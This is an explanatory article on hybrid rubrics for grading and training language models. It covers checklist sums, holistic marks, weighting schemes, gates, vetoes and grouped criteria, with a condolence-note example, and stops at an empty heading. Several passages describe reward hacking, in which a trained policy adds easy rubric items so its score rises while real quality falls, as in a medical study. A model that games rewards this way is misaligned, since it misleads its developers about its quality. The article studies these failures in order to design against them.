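# Hybrid Rubrics: Combining Checklist Items with Overall Judgment, Reference Answers and Graded Examples

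## What is a hybrid rubric, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work. Schools and universities have long marked essays with rubrics, and developers of large language models now use them to score their models' responses, both to compare models and to train them. The grader is then usually an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses. One kind of rubric is a checklist of narrow requirements. The grader marks each one as met or not met, and the score is the total of the points. The other kind has the grader read the whole response and give it a single mark. A hybrid rubric combines a checklist with some judgment of the whole response, or with comparison material, such as a reference answer, that the grader sees while marking.

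People build hybrid rubrics because checklist scores and overall judgments can disagree badly, and neither is consistently more trustworthy. A response can meet every requirement on a checklist and still be poor, or miss one and still be very good. But an overall mark is hard to check or dispute, and a grader without a checklist may never notice what a response leaves out.

### Items, sums and overall marks

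*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. Holistic rubrics yield one overall judgment. Analytic rubrics score several dimensions separately, such as accuracy or style. Atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes/no proposition, so the grader decides only whether a response meets it. Atomic criteria are called items for short. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has 48,562 items, all written by physicians.

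The usual way to turn items into a score is what Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call explicit aggregation. The judge takes each criterion separately, and the score is the weighted share that the response meets:

$$r(x,\hat{y})=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$; $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. Someone has to choose the weights, and Gunjal and colleagues set theirs by hand at 1.0 for a criterion labelled essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

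In an invented example, the task is to write a condolence note to a friend whose father has died, and the rubric has four items: the note names the loss (3 points), offers specific help (3), stays under 120 words (2) and contains no stock phrases (2). Response A is mechanical. It states that the father has died, offers to bring dinner on Thursday, and says nothing else. It meets all four items and scores 10/10, or 1.0. Response B is moving but doesn't offer help, so it scores (3 + 0 + 2 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A reader who grades each note as a whole gives A 4 out of 10 and B 9 out of 10.

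Implicit aggregation, also Gunjal and colleagues' term, falls between the sum and the free overall mark. The judge receives the whole list of criteria, with labels for their importance, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. This avoids having to set numerical weights, but it also hides how the judge weighed the criteria. A rubric-free judge works from the prompt and the response alone.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses "holistic" to mean that the model reads the entire rubric at once and returns a separate verdict on every criterion. This reduces the number of model calls, but the final score is still a sum of items rather than an overall judgment.

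### How a score becomes a reward

When developers train a model on such scores, the training depends on how each response compares with others to the same prompt. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for this, the policy (the model being trained) writes several responses to each prompt; Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16. The judge scores them all, and GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score. It then makes the policy more likely to produce the responses that scored above average and less likely to produce those below, with larger adjustments for scores further from the average. The standard version also divides by the spread of scores in the group. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) omit this step when training with a related algorithm in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. Either way, if all 16 responses score 1.0, the policy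 learns nothing from that prompt.

If the group contained only the two condolence notes, the average item sum would be 0.85, with A 0.15 above it and B 0.15 below, so training would push the policy towards notes like A. On the same scale, the overall marks are 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B. Their average is 0.65, and B is 0.25 above it, so training on these marks would push the policy towards notes like B instead. Over thousands of prompts, any gap between score and quality can also lead to reward hacking, where the training score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

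### The case for items

The main advantage of checklist items is that people can see how a score came about. If B scores 0.7, anyone can see that it lost 0.3 on the item about offering help. If the rubric's designer later decides that offers of help are presumptuous in a condolence note, she can delete that item, and every later score will reflect the change. An overall mark of 9 can't be traced or adjusted this way. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built on real Brazilian Portuguese chats, uses yes/no criteria on the grounds that a single number combining many dimensions is harder to reproduce, hides the reasoning behind it, and needs a strong judge to combine them well.

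Separate scoring also guards against the halo effect, in which one impression influences the ratings of unrelated qualities. For this reason, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call. Rao and Callison-Burch add that separate verdicts show which criteria a system needs to improve on and let developers measure which criteria are unreliable. When they ran two LLM judges over 931 criteria for research reports, the judges disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts overall, but on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis and 14 to 15% of those about enumeration and depth. One overall mark per report from each judge would not have shown that difference.

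Some requirements need little judgment. A few lines of code can check whether a note runs under 120 words. Weng and colleagues turn such limits into small programs because, they argue, a single overall score can be unreliable for strict constraints.

A judge can also overlook flaws when it isn't told what to check. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), three Claude models graded reports, some correct and some with a deliberate flaw. When asked for a free-form verdict, all three passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed 100% of the reports that had missed a finding, Haiku 83.3% and Opus 75.0%. With six hand-written checks, Sonnet caught every flaw and still passed 95.8% of the correct reports.

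This is good evidence for writing criteria down, but weaker evidence for summing them. When the experimenters rewrote the same six checks as one paragraph and had the judge apply it holistically, the judge again caught every flaw and passed 97.9% of correct reports. With a machine-generated list of twelve checks, the judge also caught every flaw but passed only 4.2% of correct reports, so the list was too strict to be useful. In that experiment, the results depended almost entirely on the content of the criteria rather than their format.

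### The case for judging the whole

Weng and colleagues use items themselves, but concede that their main weakness is that scoring criteria independently can miss how the parts of a response interact. Those interactions and trade-offs may be what distinguishes strong candidates from each other. Coherence and proportion, for example, are properties of the whole text, such as whether a condolence note is mostly about the dead man or the writer's own feelings. Chen and colleagues add that yes/no criteria separate poor responses from acceptable ones well enough, but are less able to separate good from excellent. If every strong response meets every item, they all get the same score, and GRPO has no differences between them to learn from.

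The fullest argument for this side comes from higher education, well before LLM judges existed. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, D. Royce Sadler (2009) considers essays, designs, performances and other student work with no single right answer. He argues that for many of these works, marking by preset criteria and marking holistically would give different grades even if nobody made mistakes, because any list of criteria leaves something out.

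The first step in the argument is that any list of criteria is only a sample. Published lists for written work usually hold 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had earlier collected more than 50 from such lists and could have gone on. Some works will therefore have important features that a teacher's list leaves out. A longer list does not solve this, because some criteria cannot be listed beforehand. Some become relevant only in a particular work. Others are tacit, meaning that experienced markers recognise them but cannot put them into words.

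The second step is addition. A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on any other, so a polished essay that barely addresses the question still gets points for polish. A sum also doesn't account for how criteria combine. Performance on two criteria together may be worth more or less than the two scores added up, and six criteria have 15 possible pairs. Sadler observes that markers notice when the total differs from the grade they think the work deserves, and some quietly adjust the item scores until the two match.

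He proposes a stringent test for a set of criteria. Nobody should be able to find or make a plainly outstanding work that doesn't excel on all of them, or a work that is strong on all of them but isn't good. The set of four items fails both parts of this test, because condolence note B is outstanding but misses a criterion, while note A meets every criterion but is mediocre.

Sadler's anomalies come from conversations with academics, and he does not estimate how often they occur. He also excludes tasks where the criteria cover everything that quality means, such as a problem-solving method that assessors judge on correctness, efficiency and robustness. He concludes that the failings of preset criteria do not by themselves establish a case for holistic marking. By his account, its traditional forms suffer from fatigue, drift towards leniency or severity, the order in which a marker reads the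 scripts, and what the marker knows about the student. His argument also rests on expert markers with long experience, and whether an LLM judge has anything comparable to draw on is an empirical question.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof related to the sampling argument. It shows that for any fixed and finite list of criteria, there is some true standard of quality with which the list's scores do not correlate at all. The proof does not establish whether the standards people actually hold resemble that one.

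Experiments comparing the pure forms have found no consistent winner. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that check an answer piece by piece with judges that give one verdict under a matched rubric. On the question-answering dataset ASQA, the single verdict was more accurate for all four judge models, by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points. On QAMPARI, where answers are long lists, it led by 1.75 to 7 points. On a third dataset, the piecewise method did at least as well for every judge, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four.

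*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that on instruction-following tasks, GPT-4o, now an old model, agreed with human judgments more closely under a holistic rubric (rank correlation 0.536) than under separate criteria (0.167), even though those criteria were specific to the task. Separate criteria did not consistently produce higher agreement on essays either. The paper attributes such results to how complex each measure is and how the sub-scores combine, an explanation close to Sadler's complaint about addition.

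### The forms a hybrid can take

Designers have tried to keep the visible items and still give the whole response its due. They have done so in six main ways.

| Form | What it adds to the items | On the condolence note |
|---|---|---|
| Added item | A holistic item with its own weight in the sum | A fifth line, "overall quality", worth some number of points |
| Overruling judgment | A judgment of the whole that replaces or outranks the item sum | The judge finds A cold and marks it 4/10 despite its full score on the items |
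| Level descriptors | A written account of what a response at each score level looks like | "9–10: the friend would want to keep this note" |
| Graded exemplars | Sample responses with the scores they deserve | Three earlier notes, marked 3, 6 and 9 |
| Reference answer | A response taken as good or correct, as a guide | A note by someone who writes them well |
| Baseline comparison | A fixed response to compare each new one against | The score depends on how far the new note improves on an ordinary one |

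The added item and the overruling judgment change how the final score is determined. Implicit aggregation works like the overruling judgment, since the judge sees the items but its own overall rating becomes the score. Level descriptors, exemplars and reference answers change what the grader sees, and can leave the scoring formula unchanged. A baseline does some of both, since it gives the grader something to compare the response with, and that comparison becomes the score.

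Sadler found that some university marking schemes already included the added item as a criterion labelled "overall assessment", and he objected that it double-counts whatever the other criteria cover. Weng and colleagues nonetheless base their reward on a version of it, averaging the score from the individual items with a separate 0–10 mark for the whole response. The forms can also be combined. In Rao and Callison-Burch's framework, a single rubric can include graded scales with described levels, example submissions with their correct verdicts, and reference submissions.

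## How does an overall-quality item change a checklist score?

When Weng and colleagues average the overall mark with the item score, they can vary how much it counts. Their rubric score $s_r$ is the usual weighted share of items met, except that the judge may also answer "part", which earns half the item's weight. The global score $s_g$ is the overall mark out of 10, divided by 10. Where a prompt sets limits that a program can check, the code score $s_c$ is the fraction of checks that the response passes. The reward on such a prompt is

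$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

and on a prompt with nothing for a program to check it is

$$R=\frac{s_r+\alpha s_g}{1+\alpha}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the overall mark counts toward the reward. At $\alpha=1$, the mark makes up half the reward on a prompt without code checks and a third on a prompt with them. At $\alpha=0$, it has no effect.

The code score can have a large effect. If a prompt has one checkable limit, say 120 words, $s_c$ is either 0 or 1, so at $\alpha=1$ a 121-word note loses 0.33, as much as it would lose if its overall quality fell from 10/10 to 0/10. Weng and colleagues also build the programs from the prompt, without consulting the rubric, so the same word limit can also be a rubric item and count twice.

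### Why the overall judge doesn't see the checklist

The judge that gives the global score receives only the prompt and the response. Its instructions are to consider helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, write a short explanation and then give a number. It doesn't see the rubric because the global score is meant to capture what the items miss. A judge that saw the rubric could base its score on the items, and the reward would then count them twice. Weng and colleagues try to avoid the same overlap by telling the model that writes the rubrics to leave out items such as "overall high-quality response", because the detailed items already cover much of what such an item would measure.

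Hiding the list from the judge also limits the damage from a bad list. If the rubric leaves out something important, a judge working from it may overlook it too. When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with an open-weight model as the rubric writer, ranking accuracy fell by 2.0 points for the items alone but by only 0.6 for the full reward.

The two scores still aren't fully independent. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, marks the checklist items and overall quality, so any bias it has can affect both. The ablations also don't include an overall judge that sees the rubric, so they don't show how much the separation itself helps.

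### How much weight it takes to reverse a ranking

In the condolence example, the mechanical note A scored 1.0 on the items and 0.4 overall, and the moving note B scored 0.7 and 0.9. Without a code score, the hybrid reward comes out as follows:

| α | Overall mark's share of the written weight | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

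The break-even value is A's lead on the items divided by B's lead on the overall mark:

$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{s_r^{A}-s_r^{B}}{s_g^{B}-s_g^{A}}=\frac{1.0-0.7}{0.9-0.4}=0.6$$

B wins when $\alpha$ is above 0.6. Two overall marks can't differ by more than 1, so the overall mark can never make up for an item deficit larger than $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.25$, A would beat B even if the judge gave B an overall mark of 10/10 and A a zero.

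The same calculation applies when a designer adds a fifth line, "overall quality", to the checklist. The four existing items are worth 10 points, so $\alpha=0.6$ corresponds to a line worth 6 points, twice as much as the heaviest item. A more natural-looking 3 points gives $\alpha=0.3$, and A still wins. If B had made a vague offer of help and received partial credit (an answer of "part") on that item, A's lead would shrink to 0.15 and the break-even value would fall to 0.3.

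Weng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 when they only want to rank responses. In training, they lower it linearly from 1 to 0 at step 800, roughly where their runs end, so the overall mark has no influence by then. $\alpha$ passes 0.6 at step 320. A policy that wrote notes A and B before that step would learn to write more like B, and afterwards it would learn to write more like A.

Weng and colleagues reason that responses differ plainly in helpfulness and coherence early in training, but that later in training, responses to the same prompt are close in overall quality, so the global score separates them less. That may be right for most prompts, but where large overall differences persist, as between A and B, the schedule stops rewarding those differences. They say they did not systematically test other schedules, such as a constant weight.

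### Written weight and effective weight

$\alpha$ is only the written weight. The overall mark's effect on the final score also depends on how much the marks vary. If the judge gives nearly the same mark to everything, the overall mark does little to separate the final scores, even with a large written weight. A component's effective weight is the share of the variation in the final score that it causes.

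Suppose that, among the responses to one prompt, item scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and overall marks one of 0.05, and that the two are uncorrelated. The designer weights them equally. Variances add, so the overall mark's share is

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.20^2+0.05^2}=\frac{0.0025}{0.0425}\approx 6\%$$

On paper it counts for half. To cause half the variation it would need $\alpha=4$, a written weight of 80%.

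In GRPO training, only the spread of overall marks within one prompt's group of samples matters. A judge can use the whole scale across thousands of prompts and still give 8/10 to all 16 responses to one prompt. The overall mark then adds the same amount to every reward in the group, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group average. For example, if three responses have item scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and all get an overall mark of 0.8, their rewards at $\alpha=1$ are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The item scores alone determine this order, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

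In the example, however, a constant mark halves the gaps between the rewards, from 0.10 to 0.05. Standard GRPO undoes this by dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. Weng and colleagues instead multiply by a fixed factor of 6, so when the judge gives every response the same overall mark, the policy also learns less from the checklist items.

One way to make each component's influence match its written weight is to rescale all components to the same spread before adding them. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) do this for groups of items in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They have a model sort the items into broad dimensions, which for chat are instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. Within each group of responses, they subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation, then average across dimensions. When they instead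 averaged the raw dimension scores with equal weights, dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the total, and the trained model did worse than one trained on the ordinary item sum.

Weng and colleagues don't divide the final reward by the group's spread because doing so hides how much the responses differ in quality. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 look the same after division as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The same objection applies when a designer rescales an overall mark on its own. If a judge gives seven responses 8/10 and one 7/10, rescaling puts the lower mark 2.6 standard deviations below average. That is useful if the response really is worse, but if the judge would have given it an 8 on a second reading, rescaling has turned a small error in the reward into a large one. If all eight responses get 8/10, there is no difference to rescale.

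### Equal weights, unequal gains

There is some direct evidence on whether equalising helps, though it comes from checklist items rather than overall marks. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score on responses that truly meet it minus its average score on responses that don't. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and gain $\Delta_k$, meeting it raises the expected total by an amount proportional to $w_k\Delta_k$. Criteria with equal weights therefore contribute equally only if their gains are also equal.

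With yes/no verdicts, the gain depends on how often the judge is right. A word counter makes no mistakes, so its gain is 1. If a judge checking for stock phrases passes 90% of the notes that avoid them but also 50% of the notes that contain them, its gain is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Both items are worth 2 points in the condolence rubric, but on average keeping to the word limit raises a note's score by 2 points and avoiding stock phrases raises it by only 0.8.

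The gain is also more informative than effective weight because it counts only the variation that follows real differences between responses. A component can have a large effective weight because its judge scores inconsistently.

Fan and colleagues worked mostly with graded scores, which measure how much more likely the judge is to answer "yes" than "no". On a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, had an average gain of about 22 on this scale, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. They used the correct labels, which no one has in practice, to rescale each criterion so that responses that fail it average 0 and responses that meet it average 1. This reduced the share of prompts on which the rewards ranked every response correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on another dataset, the share fell from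 37.0% to 22.0%.

To explain this, Fan and colleagues split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

$$R_i-R_j=\frac{\bar{\Delta}\,(S_i-S_j)}{K}+G_{ij}+E_{ij}$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of criteria that response $i$ really meets, $K$ is the number of criteria and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gain. $G_{ij}$ is the effect of unequal gains. It is positive when the criteria that only $i$ meets have higher gains than those that only $j$ meets, after allowing for how many there are of each. $E_{ij}$ is the rest of the judge's error. Unequal gains can therefore help or hurt: Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the gains favoured the better response, and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one. Equalising the gains sets $G_{ij}$ to zero, but it requires dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, which multiplies the error when the gain is small. The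 estimates of the gains are also rough because they come from only a few responses at a time (six per prompt in the second dataset).

A cap worked better. Fan and colleagues divide all the scores in a group into a low and a high cluster and find the median of each. They then move any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer one, so no single criterion can contribute more than the distance between the medians. This raised the 75.3% result to 77.2% and the 37.0% result to 42.1%.

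Weighting criteria by importance did not reliably improve accuracy. In a separate test, the official rubric gave hard criteria a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1, and the same weights defined the correct ranking. Using them still lowered accuracy compared with equal weights in four of ten settings and changed nothing in two.

Equalising the gains changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction for plain yes/no verdicts, so it matters little for an ordinary checklist. But it did harm with graded scores, and an overall mark is a graded score. If a judge gives good responses 8.5 on average and poor ones 7.5, the gain is 0.1 on the 0–1 scale. Multiplying the marks by ten would give the item the influence its written weight implies, but would also multiply the judge's errors by ten.

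### Counting the same quality twice

So far the overall mark and the items have been separate measurements. In practice they overlap, since a reader's impression of a note depends partly on whether it names the loss and offers help. Suppose half of the overall mark reflects what the items already cover and half reflects other qualities, $u$:

$$s_g=\tfrac{1}{2}s_r+\tfrac{1}{2}u$$

At $\alpha=1$ the reward is then $\tfrac{3}{4}s_r+\tfrac{1}{4}u$. The designer meant to split the reward evenly between the items and everything else, but the items get three times as much weight. This is a numerical example of Sadler's complaint about "overall assessment" lines. Overlap between the item score and the overall mark also reduces the overall mark's effective weight. With the standard deviations used earlier and a correlation of 0.6 between the two scores, the part of the overall mark that the items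 can't predict accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the total.

Some overlap is still useful. If the judge wrongly decides that a note fails to name the loss, an overall mark from a separate reading can partly make up for the error. Two imperfect readings of the same quality are usually better than one, provided their errors differ. Removing the overlap balances the qualities better but loses this partial correction.

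One remedy is to give less weight to criteria that move together. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare the problem to a doctor with two blood tests that both indicate inflammation, who shouldn't treat them as independent evidence. They derive an upper bound on the chance that a weighted checklist prefers the worse of two responses. The bound gets tighter as this ratio grows:

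$$\frac{(w^{\top}\mu)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}$$

The vector $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ measures how well each criterion separates better responses from worse ones, and $\Sigma$ records how the criteria vary together. Finding $\mu$ takes human preference labels. $\Sigma$ can be estimated from unlabelled scores, so Shen and colleagues use only that. They transform the scores so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread, which statisticians call whitening, and weight the transformed scores equally. In terms of the original criteria, the weights are

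$$w=\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Take three criteria with the same spread, two of which correlate at 0.8 while the third is unrelated to either. The correlated pair get weights of about 0.75 each and the third gets 1. The discount is only partial. As the correlation approaches 1, the two weights approach 0.71, so a criterion and its near-duplicate still count for about 1.4 between them.

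With GPT-4o as the judge, whitened weights picked the better response in 73.3% of pairs on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons. Weights assigned by a language model reached 72.4% and equal weights 70.0%. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the lead over the model's weights is about three pairs, but the order was the same on a much larger benchmark and with a second judge. More tellingly, when Shen and colleagues let their method search longer for criteria, accuracy with equal weights dropped from 70.0% to 66.3%, while accuracy with whitened weights barely moved, from 73.3% to 73.1%. They attribute the drop to noise from correlated criteria. They don't test a separate overall mark, though in principle it could enter the calculation as one more criterion.

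Xia and colleagues do deal with an overall score, and keep only the part of it that the items don't explain. Theirs comes from a reward model, a model trained on human preferences to output a single number, and they argue that adding it directly would reward covered aspects twice. They first standardise the dimension scores and the overall score within the group. They then use a Cholesky decomposition, a way of factoring the table of covariances, to put the components in order and strip from each one whatever the earlier ones predict. The overall score goes last. With a single item dimension, what remains of it is

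$$u=\frac{z_g-\rho z_r}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

where $z_r$ and $z_g$ are the standardised item and overall scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The calculation uses only the dimensions that a prompt's rubric covers. If a rubric has no items about style, the reward model's view of style stays in, apart from any part that the other items happen to predict.

Suppose $\rho=0.6$, note A is one standard deviation above average on the items and one below on the overall score, and note B is the reverse. Plain averaging gives both notes 0. The adjustment lowers A's overall score to −2, because notes that do this well on the items get a higher overall score on average, and it raises B's to +2. The averages are now −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B.

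The adjustment removes double counting, but it also moves the weights far from the equal ones the designer specified. In terms of the original standardised scores, the sum in this example is $0.25z_r+1.25z_g$, so for a given overall score the items now have very little effect. Once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.71, the coefficient on the items turns negative, and a response that meets more items without making a better overall impression loses reward. That may be welcome if the extra items were padding.

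In training, Xia and colleagues' adjusted score beat plain addition by about 1.5 points on a chat benchmark. They tested it only on chat because suitable reward models for science and medicine were not readily available. The method keeps the part of the reward model's score that the checklist items can't predict. That part includes qualities the rubric missed, but also the reward model's errors and any bias it has, such as toward long answers. Dividing by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ enlarges all of it, about threefold at a correlation of 0.95, when much of it may be noise.

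## How can whole-response judgment replace or overrule the item sum?

The reward remains a sum after rescaling and reweighting, so Sadler's complaint about addition still applies. Easy items can make up for a missed essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training on medical rubrics, calls this "compensation".

A third condolence note, C, reads "I'll bring dinner round on Thursday at seven and leave it on the porch." It never mentions that the friend's father has died, but it offers specific help, is short and has no stock phrases, so it scores 7/10, the same as the moving note B. If the designer adds three one-point items, for greeting the friend by name, giving a phone number and suggesting a day to visit, a longer version of C that meets all three scores 10/13, or 0.77. B meets only the first, so it scores 8/13, or 0.62.

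Giving the essential item more weight ensures that a note naming the loss beats every note that doesn't only if that item outweighs all the others combined. In the original rubric, that takes more than 7 points. Two essential items can't both outweigh all the others. Changing the weights also doesn't change how scores are combined, which Fan and colleagues treat as a separate choice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical criteria, but the trained model did no better.

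### Why a policy collects the easy items

If a policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected reward under a sum is the weighted average of those probabilities. Raising $p_i therefore always increases the expected reward at the same rate, $w_i/\sum_j w_j$, however hard the criterion is. A correct triage decision and a reminder to drink water may carry the same weight. A small model often gets the decision wrong but can produce the reminder almost every time, so its easiest way to gain reward is to add reminders.

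This argument is about which answers the reward favours, and doesn't prove that a training algorithm will find them. It does make a prediction that can be checked without training. The experimenters took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in set ways, and scored them again. On a 100-point scale, naming a relevant medical item without analysing it raised the item sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore lose its recommendation, add a term and still score higher. In training, the model's rubric score rose while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell below its starting level.

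### One mark from a judge who has read the list

Implicit aggregation removes the sum altogether. Gunjal and colleagues write it as

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,\hat{y})=f_{\phi}\big(x,\hat{y},\{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\big)$$

where $d_1,\dots,d_k$ are the criteria with their importance labels and $f_\phi$ is the judge. Nothing in the formula says how the criteria combine. The judge can give A its 4/10 and B its 9/10 whatever their items add up to, and can put C at 2/10. Of the rules in this section, this is the only one that can raise B for qualities the list doesn't mention.

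It is also the only one that guarantees nothing, because the instructions allow a judge to tick off the list and give A 10/10. The edited medical answers give some evidence that judges don't work this way. When judges used the same criteria but gave one mark for the whole answer, naming an item added 1.4 points instead of 7.3, and the 1.4-point gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Importance labels give only weak control. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on rubrics with the labels and another without, and the model trained without them scored slightly higher on HealthBench (38.8% versus 37.2%). They found fixed weighted sums more brittle than implicit aggregation but easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to the practitioner.

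### Gates and vetoes

A gate keeps the sum but makes it conditional. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train a model that answers questions about images, and label each criterion essential or additional. They multiply the weighted sum by a content mask:

$$m_{\text{content}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any essential criterion scores below } 0.5\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if two or more essential criteria score at least } 0.5 \text{ but below } 1\\[2pt] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

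A second mask sets the reward to zero for faults in form, such as repetition loops or mixed languages. Additional criteria can raise the reward only when both masks equal 1. These criteria are worth keeping, because Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained only on essential criteria scored lower, at 34.9%.

If naming the loss is the only essential item in the condolence rubric, C drops from 0.7 to 0, while A stays at 1.0 and B at 0.7. If the designer also labels the offer of help essential, B drops to 0 as well. Under the rule for partly met criteria, a small difference between notes can cause a large drop in score. A note that clearly names the loss but offers help only vaguely gets half credit on one essential item and still scores 0.85. A note that is vague about both would sum to 0.7, but the mask reduces its score to 0.

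This gate is harsher than it looks because Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores within the group of responses to the same prompt before applying the mask, so that small differences count. If the responses score from 0.92 to 0.99 on a criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. Anything in between counts as partly met. A response that falls slightly short of the group's best on two such essential criteria gets nothing, even if it scored 0.98 on both. Criteria with plain yes/no scores are not affected.

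Yu and colleagues report that their method scores 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, averaged over 15 benchmarks, than training only on a check of the final answer. The method also changes how criteria are written, checked and rescaled. Yu and colleagues did not train a version without the mask, so the gate's own contribution is unknown.

A veto is a gate on something the response must avoid. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), also about image questions, a confirmed pitfall wipes out the credit for the final answer as well as for the other criteria. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by a yes/no score for each of its "resist" criteria, which forbid particular ways of gaming the reward:

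$$r_{\text{veto}}(y)=r(y)\prod_{j\in\text{resist}} s_j(y)$$

One violation makes the product zero, however many other criteria the response meets. *CARE* attributes similar rules to earlier work, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* by Huang and colleagues (2025).

Note A meets all four condolence items, so no gate built from them can lower its score. A veto based on the whole note can, for example one that sets the score to 0 if the note "could have come from the friend's insurance company". A and C then score 0, and B keeps its 0.7. This in effect turns the overall judgment into a single yes/no question, which is easier to check than a mark out of ten but allows no intermediate answer.

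### Groups that count only when complete

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a rule called ProRubric, which sits between one gate for the whole response and no gate at all. It sorts the 20 to 30 items of a medical checklist into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns credit only if all its criteria hold:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{g} W_g\,v_g}{\sum_{g} W_g}\qquad\text{with}\quad v_g=\prod_{i\in g}c_i$$

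Here $c_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so the verdict $v_g$ on group $g$ is 1 only if every criterion in it holds. The group's weight $W_g$ is the total of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. For a criterion that describes a fault, complying means avoiding it. If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, raising $p_i$ pays at a rate equal to the group's share of the total weight times the chance that the group's other criteria all hold:

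$$\frac{W_g}{\sum_{h} W_h}\times\prod_{j\in g,\; j\neq i}p_j$$

Suppose naming the loss and offering help form one group, which earns 6 of the 10 points only when a note does both, and a policy offers help in 90% of its notes but names the loss in only 20%. Under a sum, improving either item raises the reward at a rate of 0.3. With grouping, the rate is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for naming the loss and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for offering help, so the policy gains more by improving the item it usually misses.

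The same grouping gives A 1.0 and both B and C 0.4. C can no longer regain points by adding a phone number, provided that item is in the group C has already failed. But B loses as much as C, and its gap from A doubles. Grouping works when failing one requirement makes meeting the others worthless, which may be true of the steps of an emergency referral but isn't true of offering help and mentioning the death.

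In practice, a single verdict on each group replaces the product. A language model rewrites each group as a paragraph that states what a good answer achieves, and the judge reads the whole response before returning one verdict per paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the group whatever else the response contains. A failure clause about impersonal tone would void A's 6-point group and bring A down to 0.4, level with B. The reward is still a sum across groups, so a response can make up for failing one group by passing another.

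The edited medical answers show how the rules differ. Each number is the average change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Item sum | One mark for the whole list | Groups, original wording | ProRubric groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
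| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

All three alternatives largely stop rewarding bare mentions. The needless test lowers the score most when the judge gives an overall mark or can apply a failure clause, because no item forbids it. Deleting the key advice lowers the score only a little under any rule, so changing the aggregation doesn't fix that weakness. With groups, one likely reason is that many answers had already failed the relevant group and had no credit left to lose.

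In the medical training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, all-or-nothing groups, groups with partial credit and one mark for the whole list did about equally well, and all three beat the item sum. The paper does not claim that all-or-nothing groups are the best rule.

### Prerequisites

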